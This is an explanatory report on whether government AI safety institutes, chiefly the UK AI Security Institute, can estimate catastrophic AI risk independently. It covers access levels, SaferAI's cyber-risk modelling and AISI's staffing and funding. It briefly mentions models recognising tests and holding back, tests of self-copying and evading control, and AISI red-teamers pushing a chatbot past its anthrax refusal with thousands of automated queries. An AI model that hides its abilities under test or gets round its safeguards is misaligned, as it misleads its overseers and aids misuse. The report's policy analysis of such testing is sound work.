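# Can government AI safety institutes produce their own estimates of catastrophic risk?

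## What a government risk estimate would need

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise officials on the dangers those models pose. The two most prominent are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a US center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, have similar bodies.

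Governments set up AI safety institutes partly because they fear that a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack on essential services, or an AI system that nobody can bring back under control. Whether a government should restrict a model, or spend heavily on defences against it, depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Developers make their own judgements about this, but it is much less clear that a government can make one without taking the developer's word for most of it.

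### The two institutes

Both institutes date from November 2023, when the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the summit, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

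The institutes worked by agreement with companies from the start. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST also announced that the British and American institutes had run a joint pre-deployment test, meaning a test done before the public can use the model.

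The institutes' names have changed more than their work. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* (Smith, 2025) described the new center's duties as similar to the old ones. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This name matches an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects at NASA.

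Neither the UK institute nor the US center includes a duty to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe in its description of its role. The UK institute aims to give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the US center will make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

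### Capability results and risk estimates

A risk estimate gives the likelihood of a given harm over a given period and how large the harm would be. Safety engineers in other fields already work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on international safety standards, which define the level of risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. The estimate need not be a single number. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the paper uses as an example, accepts either a verbal pairing, such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

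A capability result is a finding about what a model can do in a test. In April 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published one about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI staff had built a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over completely, which they estimate would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and took over the whole network in three of them.

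A risk estimate for the same danger would instead give a probability of harm, such as a 2 to 5 percent chance each year that criminals use this model to cause British companies a loss of more than £1 billion (these figures are invented). The 22 steps are not enough to work out either the probability or the size of the loss. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The test also did not measure how many criminals would obtain the model, how often they would try, what they could have done without it or how much each success would cost. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that capability assessments "alone cannot express risk", and they find little guidance on how to use such results in a wider model of harm.

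A further gap concerns the risk that a model will act against its operators' wishes. This risk depends heavily on how inclined the model is to do so, whereas in criminal misuse the intent comes from the criminal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends assessing a system's propensities along with its capabilities. Propensities are hard to assess in a laboratory because models increasingly recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes a model's good behaviour under test a weaker guide to its behaviour in use.

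Reassuring results need as much care as alarming ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers had limited access or resources. In the British cyber tests, for example, Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second simulated network, an industrial site called Cooling Tower. Soon afterwards, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the corporate network in six of ten, so the earlier failure was not a reliable sign of the model's limits.

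Developers largely manage without estimating likelihoods. Their safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one gets stronger safeguards (measures such as refusal training and filters, which stop a model from helping with dangerous requests). It is easier to establish whether a model can perform a task than whether an attack will happen. But setting a threshold still means judging that beyond it harm becomes too likely or too large, so a government that adopts a developer's thresholds also adopts that judgement. Ziosi and colleagues caution that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision, which seems a good reason to use wide ranges and bands that reflect the uncertainty, but a poor reason to give no estimate.

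### Degrees of independence

Government bodies that describe their work as independent can rely on developers to very different extents. In the least independent case, the government body reviews an estimate that the developer has written. If a company concludes that its new model adds little to the danger of large cyberattacks, for example, officials read the argument, question the staff and look for gaps. They may well find a bad inference or a badly run test, but they are unlikely to notice a danger that nobody at the company thought to write down.

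The body goes further when it runs its own tests on the developer's threat scenarios. A threat scenario describes how a model's use or behaviour could lead to a specific harm. For example, a ransomware gang might use the model to break into hospital networks. Officials can build a test hospital network and see how far the model gets, and their findings may contradict the developer's. But the developer still decides which dangers to test, so if it never considered attacks on water supplies, officials won't test for them either.

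An estimate is fully independent when the government body chooses the scenarios, runs the tests and reaches the probability itself. The developer can supply some of the data, as long as officials decide what the data mean. A real case may meet only part of this definition. In the Mythos Preview test, the UK institute designed the network and ran the attack, so the testing was fully independent, but the institute did not estimate a probability.

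Whose estimate it is and how much an outsider has verified are separate questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits of AI companies by how far the auditor must trust the company. In the lowest grade, "limited assurance", a small team spends a few weeks with a model and takes the company's statements largely at face value. It can find glaring problems but cannot detect intentional concealment. With months of work, internal records and staff interviews, auditors can reproduce some of the company's own tests and notice if it has selected the favourable ones. The two highest grades involve continuous monitoring, and the top one also involves verification strong enough to expose active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider neither feasible yet, and place the best current practice in the lowest grade. Even an inspector who confirmed every fact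 in a company's safety argument could, in principle, do so without estimating the probability of harm.

It also matters who pays for an assessment and who sets its terms. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Public funding means the developer no longer chooses or pays the assessor, but the developer can still restrict scope and publication if the institute has to negotiate for access.

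### Staff, computing power, access and legal authority

An independent estimate needs testers who can get a model to perform at its best, subject experts who understand how a pathogen spreads or a power grid fails, and risk modellers. The testers are seldom also subject experts. Rare and severe events have little or no record from which to calculate a frequency, and Ziosi and colleagues suggest that structured questioning of experts may have to fill the gap, though its limits for frontier AI remain underexplored. An institute without good testers will understate what models can do, and one without subject experts will end up using the developer's scenarios. If it lacks risk modellers, it can collect test results for years without producing a likelihood. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff; the US center has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC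 News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

An institute needs computing power because a model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work. The UK institute let models use up to 100 million tokens (the text fragments a model reads and writes) on each attempt at its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An institute that could afford only a tenth as many tokens would have reported a less capable model. Well-funded attackers don't face such a limit, so a test on a tight budget underestimates what a model could do in their hands, where the stakes are highest.

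Without access, an institute must either wait for the public release and test what any customer can test, or rely on the developer's account. Developers can refuse access unless the institute has legal authority to require it. ABC News reports that the US government crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, whereas AI companies have shared details of their models voluntarily. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that do give outside assessors access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The developers with the most to hide also have the strongest reason to refuse, so the models an institute does test may make the overall risk look lower than it is.

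These inputs only partly substitute for one another. An institute with staff and computing power can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the trained parameters. An institute with legal powers but no engineers would mostly obtain documents that its officials could not check. Funding is also a constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit in their lowest grade costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous verification costs several million dollars a year.

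### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. The main levels are listed below, roughly in order of how much the developer has to give up.

1. With the public interface, a tester can find out what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. This says less about the model's real abilities, because safeguards may block a request before those abilities show, and limits on usage can prevent enough attempts for a sound statistical result. If access starts on release day, harm may start then as well.
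2. A model with its safeguards removed, which evaluators call a "helpful-only" version, lets them ask what someone could do after getting round the protections. Running the same task on the guarded version then gives an idea of how much the safeguards contribute.
3. Visible reasoning is the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer. It helps a tester learn why a model failed: whether it refused, lacked the ability, or perhaps suspected a test and held back.
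4. The weights are the trained numerical parameters themselves. With these a tester can look inside the model while it runs and train it further, and so ask what abilities lie dormant and might be brought out. Such methods have found dangerous behaviour in open-weight models that questioning alone missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted this depth of access on a closed model. Some developers have offered a halfway house, such as further training through a controlled interface.
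5. Internal documents and usage data let a tester ask what the developer's own tests found, how often people attempt misuse and how often the safeguards stop them.

The first four levels all make a capability result more precise. Likelihood depends much more on the fifth, where developers' disclosure has been mixed. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes internal details of their safeguards, including known vulnerabilities and the scores that their filters assign. But Ziosi and colleagues find that companies have released only high-level anonymised statistics on usage and that disclosure in general is limited. A government that wanted to know how often criminals use a given model would have to trust the developer's count or make its own estimate from police and incident reports.

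Too little time can undo the benefit of any of these levels. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with so little time can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones, and that extra information loses much of its value because nobody has time to use it.

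## Turning test results into an estimate of harm: a cyberattack example

Capability results are probably easiest to turn into risk estimates for cybercrime, because attacks happen constantly and most of the damage can be measured in money. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published two papers on how to do this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

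### The formula

Both papers use the same basic calculation:

Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success, summed over scenarios.

In an invented example with a single scenario, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $30 million. If AI also makes attacks quicker to prepare, and attempts rise to 1,500, the expected harm reaches $45 million. A test of hacking skill might detect the change from 2 to 3 percent, but it would provide little information about the extra 500 attempts, which account for $15 million of the $25 million increase.

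"Expected" harm is an average over the ways a year might go. An expected harm of $45 million could mean 45 thefts of $1 million each, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single $45 billion disaster. A government would prepare differently for these two cases, so for catastrophes it also needs to know the probability that losses exceed some large amount.

### From a scenario to a success rate

A scenario in the SaferAI method specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios. Murray and colleagues kept nine, favouring attacks that already happen and that AI seemed likely to help with. These range from amateur phishing to sabotage of power grids and espionage by the most capable states.

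Their most detailed scenario is ransomware against small businesses. A group of about ten criminals breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems, and demands money to unlock the systems and to keep the data private.

The first task is to estimate the harm without AI. There is no register of ransomware gangs, so Murray and colleagues started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from larger operators, and assumed that about 200 of them are groups of the right size. They then estimated that 40 percent of those groups attack companies this small, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with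 a range of 75 to 500, so the central estimate is 2,000 attempts a year.

An attempt has to get through several stages, which the model takes from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. These are the main ones, with their estimated chances of success when the attackers have no useful AI:

| Stage | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
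| Gaining administrator-level control | 70% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% |

Each figure assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, so multiplying them gives an overall success rate of about 3.3 percent, or at most about 65 paying victims a year from 2,000 attempts. Counting the stages that nearly always succeed would lower the total somewhat. If AI raised only the first figure, from 60 to 90 percent, the overall success rate would rise by half, to about 4.9 percent. Even if AI made every technical stage certain to succeed, the rate could not exceed 30 percent unless AI also persuaded more victims to pay.

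To see whether reviewers would notice bad inputs, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, though the test involved only one expert and one model.

### Linking test scores to success rates

The next step is to estimate how these figures change when attackers have AI. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. When SaferAI ran its models in October 2025, the best scores it used were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

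No formula converts such a score into a chance of breaking into a company, so SaferAI asked experts. For each input, the experts imagined an AI that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task but none harder. They estimated how often ransomware gangs with full use of that AI would get into the network, and how many gangs there would be. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each estimate included a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within the range.

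This follows a modified version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgement. Participants answer individually, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer individually again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the small-business ransomware model alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability.

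Human experts judged only that model. For the other eight, SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. A government that copied this shortcut would rely on a developer's product for part of its judgement about that developer's models, although it could use an open-weight model instead.

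### Simulation and results

Each input now has a range, and multiplying the inputs together makes the range of results wider still. Even without AI, the low figures for ransomware gangs and their attempts imply 75 attacks a year, and the high figures imply 20,000. Reporting only these extremes would be misleading, because the inputs are unlikely to all be very high or very low together. SaferAI therefore used Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Many runs produce a spread of possible yearly harm, from which an analyst can calculate an average and a range.

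In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI available at the time than without AI. SaferAI had chosen scenarios in which it expected AI to help, which weakens this evidence. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task, and the range of uncertainty also widened in almost every scenario. No single input explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios, so a government that tracked only success rates would miss much of the change.

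The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original no-AI estimates, which removed some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from a flaw in the estimates.

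SaferAI compared human and simulated experts directly on the small-business ransomware model. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of losses, were up to 70 percent lower. The resulting estimates of AI's effect on total harm could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may systematically underestimate the risk, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

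### What a model test can supply

A government institute that tests models would have good evidence for some of these inputs and almost none for others.

| Input | What a model test can show | What needs other data |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | How much time a model saves in preparing an attack | How many criminal groups there are, and whether they would use the saved time to attack more often |
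| Chance of success | Which stages a model can complete on a test network | How often real companies stop an attack, and at which stage |
| Damage per success | Very little | Ransom payments, recovery costs and lost business |
| Access to the model | How hard its safeguards are to get round | How many criminals get round them, or use stolen accounts |

The missing data would have to come from police records, insurance claims, surveys of victims, companies that clean up after attacks, and intelligence agencies. Some of it concerns how criminals behave, which hacking tests don't measure. In SaferAI's workshop, several experts doubted that better AI would produce many more ransomware gangs, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is gaining an operator's trust. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operator, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others pointed out that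 gangs might avoid attacking more often for fear of attracting the police.

### Two later estimates

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to newer evidence. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. As evidence of skilled intruders' success rate, it uses the finding that Claude Mythos Preview took over the UK institute's simulated corporate network six times in ten. It calculates that giving everyone access to such a model through a public interface would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

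About 73 percent of this total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which the government's simulated network takeover does not measure. The calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If AI let them prevent three quarters of the added harm from these common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Every dollar figure also scales with the $500 billion starting point, and the range for that number alone would put the total between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

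Anterola and colleagues say they chose the other inputs themselves, for illustration. They firmly defend only one conclusion about harm, which is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. This conclusion holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime but still depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers. They also applied their method to biological weapons but stopped before reaching a number because they judged the evidence too thin.

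In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, came closer to estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They studied malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, and that worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion. Both worms relied on an unusually powerful way of breaking into common software, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked. Few attackers can develop such an "elite exploit" themselves.

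They surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, 17 to 21 people in each round, about what would happen if AI removed this obstacle. Respondents were asked to assume that an open-weight model without safeguards would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months. Under those conditions, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Officials can use this approach to see the probability of a very large loss, which an average may not show.

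### Do such numbers mean anything?

Critics can point out that a figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement but is mostly a chain of guesses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, notes that no cybersecurity benchmark linked scores to concrete threats, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack by itself. That link depends on the judgment of experts, who can be careless. In the nine-person study, one expert estimated an input with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

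The problem is worse for events that have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Presumably nobody attempts this today, so an analyst has no existing rate to adjust for AI and has to choose a figure from scratch. Their method also probably understates rare disasters, because experts give ranges for average harm and may not allow enough for extreme cases. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single danger may involve many interacting scenarios, which are hard to express in one score.

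Some critics accept numerical estimates but doubt that such elaborate modelling improves them. In the discussion of a SaferAI post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that asking experts about the final outcome would work better than modelling. SaferAI conceded that its reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Asking directly takes less work, but it gives officials less idea of which assumption to investigate when experts disagree. Halstead and Righetti used both methods. They broadly agreed with the median expert and the median forecaster on the size of the risk, but individuals disagreed sharply about particular inputs, such as how willing states would be to release a worm.

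The main argument for numerical estimates is that events can show them to be wrong. If an institute says that an AI model poses a "low" risk, almost nothing that happens afterwards will contradict it, and two officials can agree on the word while one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the crime figures don't change, analysts know they have to revise it. One of their ransomware risk models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per gang will increase enough for security companies to notice. It would be harder to show that AI was the cause, because AI models and criminal tactics keep changing at the same time.

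This argument works less well for catastrophes than for common crimes, because several quiet decades would not disprove an institute's estimate of a 1 percent chance of disaster each year. The assumptions behind the estimate are easier to check. For example, researchers could recruit moderately skilled hackers, give some of them an AI model, and count how many develop an elite exploit in three months. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability can also be shown to be wrong. The median expert in the worm survey expected AI to pass that threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster expected 2029. After Mythos Preview appeared in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked conservative. A vague statement that the danger was some years away would have been much harder to correct.

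Estimates like these, when published with their ranges and assumptions, are most useful for comparing dangers and for finding which missing fact matters most. They are much less reliable for judging whether a model falls just above or just below a legal limit.

### What an institute would need

To do this itself, an institute would need its own testers, subject experts and risk modellers, as well as many outside experts and facilitators who can get careful probabilities from specialists who rarely think in those terms. Murray and colleagues say that one scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. If nine experts each worked on nine scenarios, the study could therefore take up to 81 months of part-time work in total, from people who know both AI and cybercrime.

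The UK institute already has some relevant experience from its research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, describes safety cases as the main form of structured scenario analysis in AI safety so far, but notes that researchers have often developed scenarios and numerical estimates separately. An institute would have to combine the two to estimate harm.

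Governments have an advantage in collecting data. Criminals don't publish their failed attacks, and companies often hide successful ones to protect their reputations, so outside researchers work from scattered and contradictory figures. A government can combine police reports and intelligence with its own surveys. The British department that houses the UK institute already publishes the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which SaferAI used as a source.

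Data on how criminals use AI are harder to get without the developers' help. Murray and colleagues describe a study that drew on records from Google's threat-intelligence teams and covered more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. An institute could ask for such records, but it would need a way to check that they were complete.

An institute would also need to update its estimates often. By July 2026, the best models scored about 93 percent on Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it was too easy to distinguish between those models. An institute that had based its estimates on Cybench would have had to choose harder tests and ask the experts many of its questions again.

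## The UK AI Security Institute's staff, money and published judgements

AISI is probably better placed than any other government institute to estimate catastrophic risk. It can afford the experts, it has tested more than 30 advanced models, and its directors can write to the prime minister and be listened to. But its published findings so far are mostly about what models can do, and it gave no probability for the central conclusion of its gravest public warning, issued in November 2026.

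### Money

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its funding as £66 million a year on its website. In July, DSIT (2026), the science department that then housed AISI, reported an allocation of £240 million over the four financial years to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year. The lower figure may not mean a cut, because the £240 million comes from the research budget alone and may leave out some running costs. The US center will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

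Salaries take up less of the British budget than one might expect. The maximum salary outside the senior leadership is £145,000 a year. A hundred people on that salary would cost £14.5 million before pensions and employer's taxes, or 22 percent of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, research grants and tests. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

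Risk modelling would cost little compared with these sums. Studying nine cybercrime scenarios with SaferAI's method could take experts up to 81 months of part-time work. Even at full-time hours and AISI's top rate of pay, that work would cost just under £1 million. Facilitators and data would add to the cost, and biological weapons and loss of control would each need a separate study. Still, a lack of money is unlikely to be what stops AISI from publishing a likelihood.

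### Staff

Finding the people is harder. AISI's technical staff of about 100 work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards, alignment (whether models behave as intended), control, autonomy, human influence and society's resilience. An even split would put about a dozen people on each subject. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

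There is little doubt that AISI's staff are skilled at getting models to perform. In spring 2026, four AISI experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they ran a custom program that sent it thousands of questions until it complied. AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

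AISI's capacity to model risk is less visible. Its website lists technical, policy, operations and strategy teams, but no group that turns test results into likelihoods. Some of its staff may well do this work, perhaps with the intelligence agencies, but outsiders can't judge how good they are at it.

AISI competes for recruits with companies that pay far more. Many of its workers gave up multimillion-dollar packages, the New York Times reported, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people AISI wants as some of the most heavily recruited in their fields. Civil servants must normally be hired through fair and open competition, but the Commission can allow exceptions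 when a department urgently needs specialist skills for a fixed period. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing among the exceptions, on a 24-month appointment.

Short contracts bring people in quickly but also mean that they leave sooner, which probably harms estimates more than tests. Unlike a test result, an estimate needs revising as evidence comes in, and analysts get better at judging probabilities by seeing how their earlier guesses turned out.

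AISI does not appear to publish how many staff leave each year, but several of its leaders have left. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, left for a more senior post at DSIT. His successor, interim director Adam Beaumont, returned in 2026 to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist in June 2026, had left by October.

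### Computing power

AISI has priority access to a national public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. One of the programme's machines, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. DSIT has committed £1 billion to increase the capacity of the country's AI research computers twentyfold.

These machines are much more useful for some tests than for others. AISI can run an open-weight model on a public supercomputer as often as it likes and train it further to see what abilities emerge. It can also use the supercomputer to develop its own tools, such as programs that generate thousands of prompts to get past a chatbot's refusals, and to run the simulated networks that models attack.

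Closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT run only on servers that the developer owns or rents, so AISI tests them by sending prompts to those servers. The developer decides which version of the model answers, how many prompts it will accept and how long the access lasts. More supercomputers in Bristol would not change this, because AISI can use a closed model only as much as the developer allows, whether free or for a fee, and has no legal power to demand more.

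In principle, a developer could install a copy of its model on a secure government machine, but it would have to hand over the weights.

### Place in government and leadership

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT, divided its work among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the new arrangement, although AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department in late November.

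The move brings AISI closer to the person who would have to act on a warning. It also puts AISI in the department that now leads on AI strategy and on getting civil servants to use AI, alongside a new taskforce meant to help AI benefit growth. Officials who promote AI may not welcome a colleague's estimate that it could cause a catastrophe. This tension isn't new, since DSIT had the same mixture of duties. AISI has been a directorate within a department, which gives it little formal protection from ministers who dislike its conclusions.

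Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete helped set up AISI and had earlier founded a company that managed household bills. He had also advised a Conservative education secretary and been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). Burnikell is a career official who had led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*.

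### Staff from the companies under test

Much of AISI's technical expertise comes from the companies whose models it tests. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer in June 2026, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. AISI advertises its senior OpenAI and DeepMind alumni when it recruits. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

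This could bias an estimate in several ways. Staff might own shares in a developer. AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale cost him a large potential gain, because investors valued the company at about $4 billion in early 2023 and may soon value it at $900 billion. The prospect of a future job is harder to deal with. A tester on a two-year contract may hope to work for a developer next, and could hesitate to embarrass one. A committee letter on the UK Parliament website expresses a related concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role.

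Shared assumptions may matter more than either. People who learned to think about AI's dangers at OpenAI may choose the same threat scenarios as OpenAI's safety team. AISI could then produce an estimate that is formally its own but still misses the risks that the developer overlooks.

The usual reply to concerns about hiring from industry is that almost nobody else has the skills. Few people outside the leading developers have trained or attacked a frontier model. AISI also recruits elsewhere, including from universities and the intelligence agencies. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests that its industry background has not made it lenient.

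This reply works better for tests than for estimates. An attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds or fails regardless of the tester's career plans. But estimating a probability takes much more judgement, so AISI would need to publish its scenarios and reasoning, and to include experts with no ties to the industry. The surveys by SaferAI and GovAI suggest that outside experts can contribute a good deal without having worked on a frontier model.

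### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

The government created AISI to find out what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they may create and how Britain should respond, according to *Director AISI*, the Civil Service's advertisement for the director's post. AISI's public work deals mostly with what these systems can do. The broadest account of that work is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

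The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists five main areas of measurement. Estimating harm in any of them would also require information that a model test cannot supply.

| Area | What AISI investigates | What an estimate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | How much models can help with cyberattacks | How often criminals attack, and what their successes cost |
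| Biology and chemistry | How much models can assist with work in these fields | How many people want to build a weapon, and what else stops them |
| Autonomous behaviour | Whether models can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control | Whether a model would try this in real use, and whether anyone would stop it |
| Safeguards | How well a model's protections prevent misuse | How many people try to get round them |
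| Human influence | How models could change people's views | Who would use them for this, and on what scale |

These measures describe models and their safeguards, and none is a probability of harm. AISI does supply the "hard numbers" that the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* promised, but they are easy to confuse with probabilities of harm because both can be percentages. For example, Mythos Preview's 30 percent success rate on the simulated company network did not mean a 30 percent chance that somebody would use it to take over a real one.

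The report is also old for this field. It came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI was still promoting it on its website in November 2026. AISI publishes newer results for individual models, such as its findings on Mythos Preview, which appeared six days after Anthropic announced the model. Like the report's findings, these are capability results.

### The letter of November 2026

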